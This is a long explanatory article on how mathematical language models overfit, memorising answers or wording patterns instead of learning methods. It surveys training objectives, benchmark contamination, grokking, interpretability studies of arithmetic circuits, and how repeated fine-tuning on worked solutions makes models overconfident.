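# Memorisation and general problem-solving in mathematical language models: how overfitting arises, how it is detected, and what reduces it

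## What overfitting means for a model that does mathematics

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Given a mathematics problem, it usually writes some lines of working and then an answer. A correct answer does not show how the model got it. The model may have memorised the answer to the same problem in training, memorised a way of handling problems with similar wording, or learned a method that works on new problems. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while its results on unseen examples stall or get worse. In mathematics, this usually means it is memorising answers and wordings instead of learning methods.

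### How training works

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and log is the natural logarithm. A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss on the same text slightly.

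Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large, general collection of text. Beam, a recent model whose weights anyone can download, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties.

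The loss gives no extra weight to the tokens that matter mathematically. In a line such as "so 5 × 12 = 60", the 60 counts for as much as the "so". In their survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) argue that this objective favours local coherence over derivations that hold from start to finish, and so can encourage shortcuts. That is a fair description of the objective, but a model trained on it may still learn to calculate, because doing a long calculation is often the surest way to predict its last line.

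Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, in this case on problems paired with worked solutions. Each solution gives step-by-step reasoning, which papers call chain of thought, and ends in an answer. The loss can be the same as in pretraining, as it was when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. But the training data shrink from billions or trillions of tokens to a few thousand problems, which developers run through repeatedly. Each full pass is called an epoch.

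Training repeatedly on the same written solution encourages memorisation. A solution can be worded in many ways, so a model that has learned only the method cannot predict whether a particular solution says "she has 60 pens" or "that makes 60 pens", and its loss on that solution stays above zero. Storing the solution word for word can remove the remaining loss, so training can still favour memorisation after the model has learned the method.

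Reinforcement learning with checked answers does away with the written solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training openly available models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out a single step of it. The trainer draws a question and has the model write several solutions. A checking program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it judges the solution correct and 0 if not. The update then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. In *Tulu 3* the training maximises the average of this quantity:

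v(x, y) − β × KL

The term v is 10 when the solution y answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise. KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training that rewards correct final answers, sums up the difference from imitation as "check the destination, skip the path". The model has no fixed wording to copy, which removes one reason to memorise, but a stored answer still earns the same reward as sound reasoning. So does a faulty derivation that reaches the right number. Questions are also repeated during training. In one set of *Tulu 3* experiments, the model went through 7,473 school-arithmetic questions about 13 times. Recent runs are far larger, with Reflection AI generating more than 100 million attempts for Beam over four weeks.

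### Held-out problems and the benchmarks

Since memorising and learning a method both improve results on the training questions, developers keep some problems out of training. They use some of these, the validation set, during development to compare settings or decide when to stop training, and leave the rest, the test set, until the end. Validation loss is the average next-token penalty on examples outside the training set. The validation and test sets have to be separate because choosing the version of a model that scores best on a set of problems fits that choice to those problems, even if the model never trained on them.

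The same few benchmarks come up throughout this literature:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 high-school competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, and MATH-500 is a random selection of 500 from the test problems.
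- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students which the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, sets as 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999.

The split between training, validation and test sets varies between papers. *VinePPO* (2024) divided the 7,473 GSM8K training problems into 7,100 for training and 373 for validation, and left the 1,319 test problems alone. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved 4,500 MATH test problems into training, out of concern that collecting so many solutions to only 7,500 training problems might lead to overfitting. It tested on the remaining 500, now known as MATH-500. A model that uses the enlarged training set has therefore trained on nine tenths of the original MATH test.

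The clearest sign of overfitting is a gap between results on training problems and results on test problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, 164 from the training split and 115 from the test split. MetaMath-13B, an open model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the training-split problems and 5.2% of the test-split ones. The training-split problems don't appear to have been easier, since GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both did slightly worse on them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a much stronger model, showed almost no gap, solving 93.9% of the training-split problems and 94.8% of the test-split ones.

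Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), who run the MathArena platform, make a similar comparison for current models in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Each month they build questions from newly published research papers, and they report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before their release as on editions from after it.

### Three things a model may have learned

A small gap between training and test scores is encouraging, but a test score only counts right answers, and a model can reach a right answer in three different ways.

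A model that solves a problem correctly may have stored the text or the answer of that one problem. AIME is useful for detecting this because a blind guess is right only one time in a thousand. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examined a model on AIME problems where its reasoning never reached a conclusion. The model still gave the right answer to 6.6% of such problems from the 1983 to 2024 exams, but to none from the 2025 exam, which took place after its training data ended. This looks like recall, though the evidence is thin. Only 19 of the 2025 problems were unfinished, and a model with a 6.6% success rate would get all 19 wrong by chance more than a quarter of the time.

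Moon (2026) reports a smaller but more striking case in *The Price of Thinking*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, set to low effort, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few to include any hidden working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems at the same positions in the 2026 exam.

The model may instead have memorised a solution pattern that it applies when it sees familiar wording. Huang and colleagues describe models that apply a technique from the training set "blindly", without checking whether it still fits the altered problem. Such a pattern is more flexible than a stored answer because it can work with new numbers. It still counts as memorisation because it is tied to particular wording and fails when the same wording is used for a different question.

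Or the model may have a general method: a procedure that gives right answers on problems of a kind, whatever their wording or numbers.

Memorisation can look like problem-solving when a test has either of two weaknesses. If test problems have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well by recalling answers. If the test problems closely resemble the training problems, it can score well by reusing memorised patterns, even without a leak. To address the second weakness, Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that share a template or differ only in superficial details when they built GSM8K, which they said makes scores on held-out problems much more meaningful.

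Moon found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems across the two versions of AIME 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28. The exam took place in February, just after Fable 5's documented knowledge cutoff in January, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But its score doesn't rule out a large stock of patterns learned from decades of earlier contests. A pattern that works on every new exam is hard to distinguish from a general method until someone alters a problem so that the pattern fails.

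### Why a good mathematician also stores things

Storing information is not in itself a fault. In one of the sample problems in GSM8K, Beth bakes cookies by the dozen, and nobody can solve it without knowing that a dozen is 12. A model can use this fact, like multiplication tables and theorems, on problems it has never seen, so storing such knowledge is not memorisation in the sense that matters for overfitting.

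Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, showed that mathematics depends partly on narrow, specialised parts of a model's weights. They took OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and removed the components of its weights that it uses most when reciting training text. Verbatim recitation fell to 3–16% of its former level and performance on mathematics to 66–74%, while logical reasoning stayed at 95–106%. On a GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had stored the sums themselves or whether exact arithmetic needs very specialised parts of the network.

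Memorisation and general problem-solving also seem to grow together. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats memorisation as the foundation from which generalisation emerges, and contrasts this with classical learning theory, which treated the two as opposites. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found the reverse dependence. The parts of the network that handled memorised cases included the parts that did the general computation. On either account, a developer who tries to remove memorisation risks damaging the general method too.

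### One problem in four versions

In a typical GSM8K-style problem, pens come in packs of 12, Mara buys 5 packs and gives away 15 pens, and the task is to find how many are left. The solution is 5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 15 = 45.

Suppose three learners have all trained on this problem. The first has stored the answer, 45. The second has stored a rule for problems that mention packs: multiply the first two numbers and subtract each new number that follows. The third works out what happens to the pens. The table gives their answers to the original problem and three altered versions.

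| Version | Stored answer | Stored pattern | General method (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Same-method variant: Mara buys 7 packs and gives away 20 pens | 45 | 64 | 64 |
| Irrelevant detail: "4 of the packs are blue" | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| Changed-method variant: Mara gives 7 pens to each friend until fewer than 7 remain | 45 | 53 | 4 |

All three learners solve the original problem correctly, so reinforcement learning would reward them equally. Changing the numbers catches the learner with the stored answer but not the one with the pattern, because 12 × 7 − 20 is the correct calculation. When the blue packs are added, the learner with the pattern fails because it subtracts the irrelevant 4, while the learner with the stored answer passes because the right answer is still 45. Huang and colleagues prevented this in their own altered problems by making sure that every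 new answer differed from the old one.

Patterns also vary in how tightly they fit. A learner who subtracts only the number after "gives" would ignore the blue packs and correctly answer 45, but would still get the version with friends wrong. Mara can give 7 pens each to 8 friends, which uses 56 of her 60 pens and leaves 4, whereas subtracting 7 once leaves 53.

A learner can get the changed-method variant wrong without having memorised the original problem, because the variant is also harder and requires division with a remainder. The specific wrong answer is more informative. An answer of 45 or 53 suggests that the learner is relying on the original problem, while a 5 more likely comes from a mistake in the division.

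## How recalled answers and computed answers differ inside the network

A right answer does not show how a model reached it, so some researchers look inside the network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and the units that produce them are called neurons. Researchers can read every activation, switch off neurons to see which answers go wrong, or copy activations from the model's run on one problem into its run on another. Most of this work concerns simple sums, because researchers can list them all and already know the correct method.

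### Grokking

Modular arithmetic provides a clear case of a network that first memorises and then learns a method. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, much as a 12-hour clock turns 9 + 5 into 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, on part of each table of such equations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network could fill in the missing entries only by finding the rule.

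In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all the training equations right within 1,000 updates. It had very little success on the held-back equations until about update 100,000, and took close to a million updates to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on the held-back equations rose from about update 100 to update 100,000, then fell. A developer watching those curves would have correctly diagnosed overfitting and stopped the run long before the network learned to divide. Power and colleagues called the late jump in accuracy "grokking".

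The long delay between memorising the training examples and learning the rule was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could learn it. On a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing one more percentage point of data lengthened the delay by 40–50%. With much more data, the training and validation curves rose together and there was little delay. On one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its training equations and did not find the rule within 100,000 updates, even with 95% of the table.

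### A circuit that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer learns when it is trained to add modulo 113. They trained it for 40,000 epochs on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly, and after around 10,000 epochs it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly.

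The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turns a number a into the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so that 113 steps always make a whole number of full turns. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the circle takes care of the remainder. The first layer stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and the later parts of the network combine them using identities from school trigonometry:

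cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the c that equals the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

A smaller example is 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step round the circle is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The angle for 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the angle for 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and the second gives about 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is two steps round the circle and so the angle for 2. The table shows the scores of the seven candidate answers, first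 with this one frequency and then with k = 2 added.

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 1 and k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answers from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies are needed more with 113 candidates, because a single frequency always leaves some wrong answer with a score above 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

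To check that the network worked this way, the researchers deleted frequencies from its output. Deleting any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The network was therefore using one general method for all 12,769 pairs, and the rest of its output was slightly harmful.

Other networks solve modular addition differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that a change in training settings can produce a different circuit, and that simpler networks without attention layers use many more frequencies than one-layer transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes a network's final frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights already favour some components over others.

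### Memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on them at each point in training by deleting them and recording the loss on the training pairs. The deletion should barely change the loss if the network has only stored its answers, but should raise it sharply if the network computes them.

For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 it still did poorly on unseen pairs, but deleting the frequencies hurt its answers on the training pairs more and more, because the circuit was forming. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000 the memorised solution disappeared and the test loss suddenly dropped. The jump that gives grokking its name therefore came at the end of a gradual process, when the network lost its stored answers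 after it had already learned the method.

Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, explains the order. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the circuit needs, so when both solutions fit the training pairs, weight decay gradually removes the stored answers. The sum of the squared weights fell most sharply during this clean-up. With less weight decay the networks took much longer to grok, and without weight decay or some substitute for it they did not grok at all.

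However, Power and colleagues' million-update run used no weight decay. They trained on small random batches, whereas Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every update. This may account for the difference in results, since the randomness of small batches also helped the network generalise in Power and colleagues' comparisons. Weight decay was still the most effective aid they tried, cutting the data needed by more than half compared with most alternatives.

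In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking mainly by the size of the network's weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss is L-shaped, staying low once the weights are large enough, while test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data perfectly while its weights are still far above the range where it generalises. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

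These results do not carry over directly to fine-tuning a language model. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on the same 3,800 or so sums thousands of times, and a single compact rule covered all of them. A fine-tuned model starts with a great deal of mathematics in its weights, and no single rule covers its training problems.

### Arithmetic as a collection of narrow rules

Pretrained language models can add without being trained specifically for it, and their internal mechanism is messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which the model must answer immediately, without working. To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's activations with those from a different arithmetic problem and measured how much the answer changed.

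In Llama 3 8B, the components they identified this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the task. Within them, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Most of these neurons each followed a simple rule. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a single feature of one input, such as the first number being even. No single rule determined the answer. When the correct answer was 158, many neurons each raised its score slightly, and together they made it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind.

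They then switched off all the neurons behind one type of rule. Accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell by less on other sums. This partial drop is what one would expect if several rules support every answer. The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, but those neurons added less to the score of the correct answer.

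A rule for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 is more general than a stored answer but less general than a method such as column subtraction. It applies to any subtraction with a result in that range, even one that was not in the training data, but a collection of such rules can fail on problems that column subtraction would solve.

The researchers also checked whether one mechanism replaced another during training, as happens in grokking. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training, the rules built up gradually and accounted for most of the arithmetic throughout. The earliest copy they analysed, from step 23,000, was the first that did arithmetic well, so the model could have passed through a memorising stage before that.

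In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a related division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Using the method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, they built a substitute for the model in which 30 million "features", units that are easier to interpret than neurons, replace parts of the original. They then traced which features led to an answer and tested the result by changing those features in the real model.

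For 36 + 59, the trace shows two routes running in parallel. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and goes from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The step from 6 and 9 to 5 is a lookup, so the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

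The model also used that stored entry outside explicit sums. The same 6-plus-9 feature was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended, and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year 1995. The year follows from adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that a stored fact can be part of a general method, since nothing in the citation's wording indicates that a sum is needed.

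When asked how it had worked out 36 + 59, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how people explain addition, but it does not match the trace. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence of the method it used, at least for steps it does not write out. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes.

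### Wrong answers stored on top of right ones

Stored and computed answers to ordinary sums are hard to tell apart because both are correct. In *Reason to Rote*, Du and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching a model some wrong answers. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, replacing the true sum in 5% of them with a random number that differed from it in every digit. For example, the model might see 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the true sum is 5485. No method of addition produces 7143, so a model that gives this answer must have stored it.

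The model first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the true first digit for nearly all of the corrupted sums, although its training data contained only false first digits for them. After step 5,000 it began switching to the false answers, and by the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly while still adding unseen numbers correctly.

This is the reverse of the order in grokking. A likely reason is that the model reads four-digit numbers as digits, which show the structure of addition, whereas the symbols Power and colleagues used hid it. The model also saw only 40,000 of the 16 million possible sums. Under those conditions, learning the rule is quicker than memorising the sums.

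The model kept computing the true answers even after it had stored the false ones. Du and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer as though they were the final output. For sums with false training answers, the next-to-last layer gave the true first digit about half the time and the false one about a tenth of the time. The last layer almost always gave the false digit.

The change was small at the level of single neurons. One neuron in the trained model fired strongly for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, a rule much like those in Llama 3. For the corrupted example 3536 + 4028 = 6108, whose true sum is 7564, its activation had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, but its general pattern was nearly intact, so the model still used the rule with an exception for this example. When the researchers restored activations from before the memorising stage, the model mostly stopped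 giving the false answers and could still add.

Recall of memorised false answers also depended on the intermediate step in a task about people. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to work out that the mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew has a crush on. If the model has memorised a false answer to the question, it should not, in principle, need Drew. Yet erasing the traces of Drew from the middle of the network damaged recall of the false answers, though less than it damaged correct answers to unseen questions.

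### Removing memorisation by its curvature

Experiments with planted errors require a list of which answers are false. Nobody has such a list for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, so Merullo and colleagues, at the AI research company Goodfire, looked for a general sign of memorisation in the weights. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction.

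For a single memorised passage, the curvature of the loss is high, since a slight change to the right weights destroys the recitation. But when the loss is averaged over many passages, the directions that few passages use are flat. Suppose a small change to the weights in one direction ruins one memorised passage out of 1,000 and raises its loss by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.005. A change that disturbs something every passage depends on, such as grammar, might raise each loss by only 0.1, but the average then also rises by 0.1.

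The edit works on one table of weights at a time, and splits it into components. Each component reads one pattern in the layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. Its score is:

score = λ × μ

Here μ is the typical strength of the input pattern over about 20 million tokens of text, and λ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output pattern. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by score and kept the highest-scoring ones that together made up 60% of the total score. They set the rest to zero in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B.

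The curvature edit nearly eliminated verbatim recitation and spared logical reasoning, but it cut mathematics scores by about a third. It did not require a list of passages to forget. A rival method trained on such a list left the model reciting 60% of a set of historical quotations that neither method had used, compared with 16% after the curvature edit. The curvature edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its average loss from about 2.95 to 3.13.

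In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, the same kind of edit reduced recall of the wrong labels from 82% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%, so, as with the false sums, memorising the wrong answer had often not erased the right one.

On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the edited model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same test stayed at about 26%. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language companion to the paper, attributes most of the loss on mathematics benchmarks to calculation errors and compares the stored patterns to multiplication tables.

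Low average curvature shows that few texts use a component, which doesn't mean that the component stores memorised sums. A precise adding circuit would also have low average curvature, because most text contains no sums. Facts behaved in a similar way. The model kept common ones, such as a country's largest city, and lost most of its accuracy on rare ones, such as who runs a company. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reuse of its 6-plus-9 feature makes a precise adding circuit more plausible, though it is a different model. Whether the model memorised its sums or computed them, the edit can't cleanly separate memorising from problem-solving in mathematics.

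### Where general skill comes from

Another way to distinguish recalled answers from computed ones is to trace them back to the training text that influenced them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, influenced the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and simple equations, with the working written out.

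The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it. Since that is impossible at this scale, they approximated it:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

The term ∇L(x) describes how the document's loss changes with the weights, and ∇f does the same for the log-probability of the answer. H is the curvature of the training loss, estimated with a technique related to that of Merullo and colleagues. A document scores high if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

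The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with other slope problems with different numbers. Many of the top documents for slopes showed how to calculate one, as a formula or in code, and code was heavily over-represented among influential documents for all the mathematical tasks.

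A general method would produce that pattern, which is hard to explain by recall of particular answers. However, the researchers chose types of question that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. They found shared influence within a type of problem, but did not show that learning about slopes helps with equations.

If models learn procedures from text, training them on more procedures should help. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests this by training models briefly on abstract, rule-generated data before ordinary pretraining on language, code or mathematics. The brief training improved the results of later pretraining in several domains and at several model sizes. Because this experiment changes the training data, it supports the causal claim more directly than influence estimates can.

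Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, went further and controlled all of a model's training data. They wrote a program that generates school-style word problems about items such as classrooms and backpacks, and trained a small GPT-2-type model on these problems alone. All arithmetic was modulo 23, to keep calculation easy. In one problem, each film studio at a school has 9 daypacks and 13 messenger bags, which makes 22 backpacks, and the school has 7 film studios. The total is 7 × 22 = 154, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. The hard part is finding the chain of steps, because the sentences come in random order and some are irrelevant.

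Ye and colleagues designed their problems so that memorised solution patterns would not help a model solve them. Removing a problem's names, numbers and sentence order leaves a template that shows which quantity depends on which. Their harder problems had at least 90 trillion templates, far more than a model with about 100 million weights could store. They also divided the templates so that none in the test set had appeared in training.

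The model solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on. Its training problems had at most 21 operations, but it also generalised to problems with 28 to 32. It almost always wrote the shortest solution. When the researchers decoded its activations, they found that it had identified the quantities it would need before writing the first step. It had also worked out dependencies between quantities that the question did not involve, which its training solutions never required.

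This is the strongest evidence here that a language model can learn a general method by predicting text, at least when it cannot succeed by storing patterns from its training data. Models can rely much more on stored patterns with web text and benchmark problems, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4.

### What carries over to current models

The largest models in these experiments date from 2024, and the clearest results come from networks thousands of times smaller. The tasks are also narrow. Nikankin and colleagues and Du and colleagues studied answers that a model gives immediately, with no written working, and Du and colleagues leave long written reasoning to future work. A current model may write thousands of tokens to solve a competition problem. It can work through a sum digit by digit or check it with a second method, so a weakness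 in its mental arithmetic may not make the final answer wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues suggested that improving models' mathematics might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Training has changed since, mainly through reinforcement learning with checked answers, and in Moon's test Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems from AIME 2026. That score does little to show whether the narrow rules have gone, because the model could be using the same sort of rules for single steps and organising them better.

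The reuse of stored pieces is the finding most likely to hold in larger models, since it appeared in both a toy adder and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The timing of grokking is the least likely to hold, because it depended on tiny datasets and particular weight decay settings. Goodfire lists as an open question where advanced, reasoning-heavy mathematics would fall if someone applied the curvature edit to a more capable model. Until someone does, whether such a model follows a method or a familiar pattern across a whole problem can only be judged by its answers to problems it has not seen.

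## Overfitting when a model is fine-tuned on worked solutions

The paper that introduced GSM8K contains an early and unusually detailed record of overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions, for 100 epochs instead of their usual 20. On the test problems they tracked the loss and two scores, test@1 and test@100, where test@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. For test@1 the model wrote one solution, always taking the most probable next token. For test@100 it wrote 100 solutions, picking tokens partly at random so that the attempts could differ.

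The test loss soon began to rise, which is the usual sign of overfitting, but test@1 kept improving almost throughout. Test@100 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, but a developer who looked only at test@1 would have seen no reason to stop training.

### Why the loss can rise while answers improve

The loss depends on how much probability the model gives to one particular written solution. Suppose the reference solution to a test problem opens with a name, but the model prefers to open with "In May". After a few epochs, the model might give the name a probability of 1%, a loss of 4.6 on that token. After many more, it might give the name 0.01%, a loss of 9.2. The loss has doubled, but the model still opens with "In May" and may reach the same correct answer.

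*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a similar effect in pretraining. A model with 1 billion weights was trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its validation loss began to rise while its scores on other tests kept improving. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it rates the right option above the wrong ones, and the gap between those ratings kept widening.

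*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) reports loss curves of the same shape from a run on a few hundred mathematics problems. Training loss fell from 0.476 to 0.004 over 1,000 updates. Validation loss reached its minimum of 0.374 at update 200 and then rose to 0.826, so the probability the model gave to a typical reference token fell from about 69% to 44%. The paper interprets this as the model learning general reasoning patterns up to update 200 and then shifting to copying exact sequences. The near-zero training loss does point to copying, but the rise in validation loss doesn't by itself show that the model solved fewer problems. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) saw competition scores improve over many epochs while validation loss rose.

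### What a hundred attempts reveal

If a model has a probability p of solving a particular problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that problem:

test@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The score on a whole test set is the average of this quantity over its problems, so it depends on how the model's chances are spread across them. The table compares two imaginary models. One has a 30% chance of solving each problem. The other is certain to solve 35% of the problems and has no chance of solving the rest.

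| Attempts per problem | 30% chance on every problem | Certain on 35%, hopeless on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 66% | 35% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 35% |

The all-or-nothing model scores higher when each model gets one attempt per problem, but more attempts don't help it because each one repeats the first. The other model has a 30% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, so the probability that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.7^100, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion.

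Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall in test@100 to a shift towards all-or-nothing results on each problem. As the model repeatedly sees the same solutions, it becomes overconfident, giving its preferred continuation a higher probability than its accuracy justifies. The loss encourages this because it keeps falling until the reference token has a probability of 1. With only one solution per problem, the training set does not reward the model for giving probability to alternatives. The extra confidence does harm only on new problems where the model's preferred approach is wrong, because most of its hundred attempts then repeat the same mistake.

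Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, tested this explanation on a newer model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems, training it to give the answer without any working. Over four epochs its test@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4% while its test@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. Even the score after one epoch reveals very uneven chances. If every problem had the average chance of 4.4%, then 256 attempts would solve practically all of them, not 65.2%. (Some of these successes must also be luck, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers.)

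Chen and colleagues then measured the probability the model gave to its single most likely answer. This probability rose with each epoch, but by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. Training on easy problems was the most harmful. Late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest level of MATH worsened the model's results over 256 attempts.

To check that confidence was the cause, they replaced the usual loss with the negative logarithm of test@N itself:

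loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the reference answer. With N set to 256, training puts almost no pressure on the model to raise p beyond about 1/256. Models trained this way were less confident and did better when allowed many attempts, though worse when allowed one. Limiting confidence restored much of the lost performance, which suggests that overconfidence caused the drop rather than merely accompanying it.

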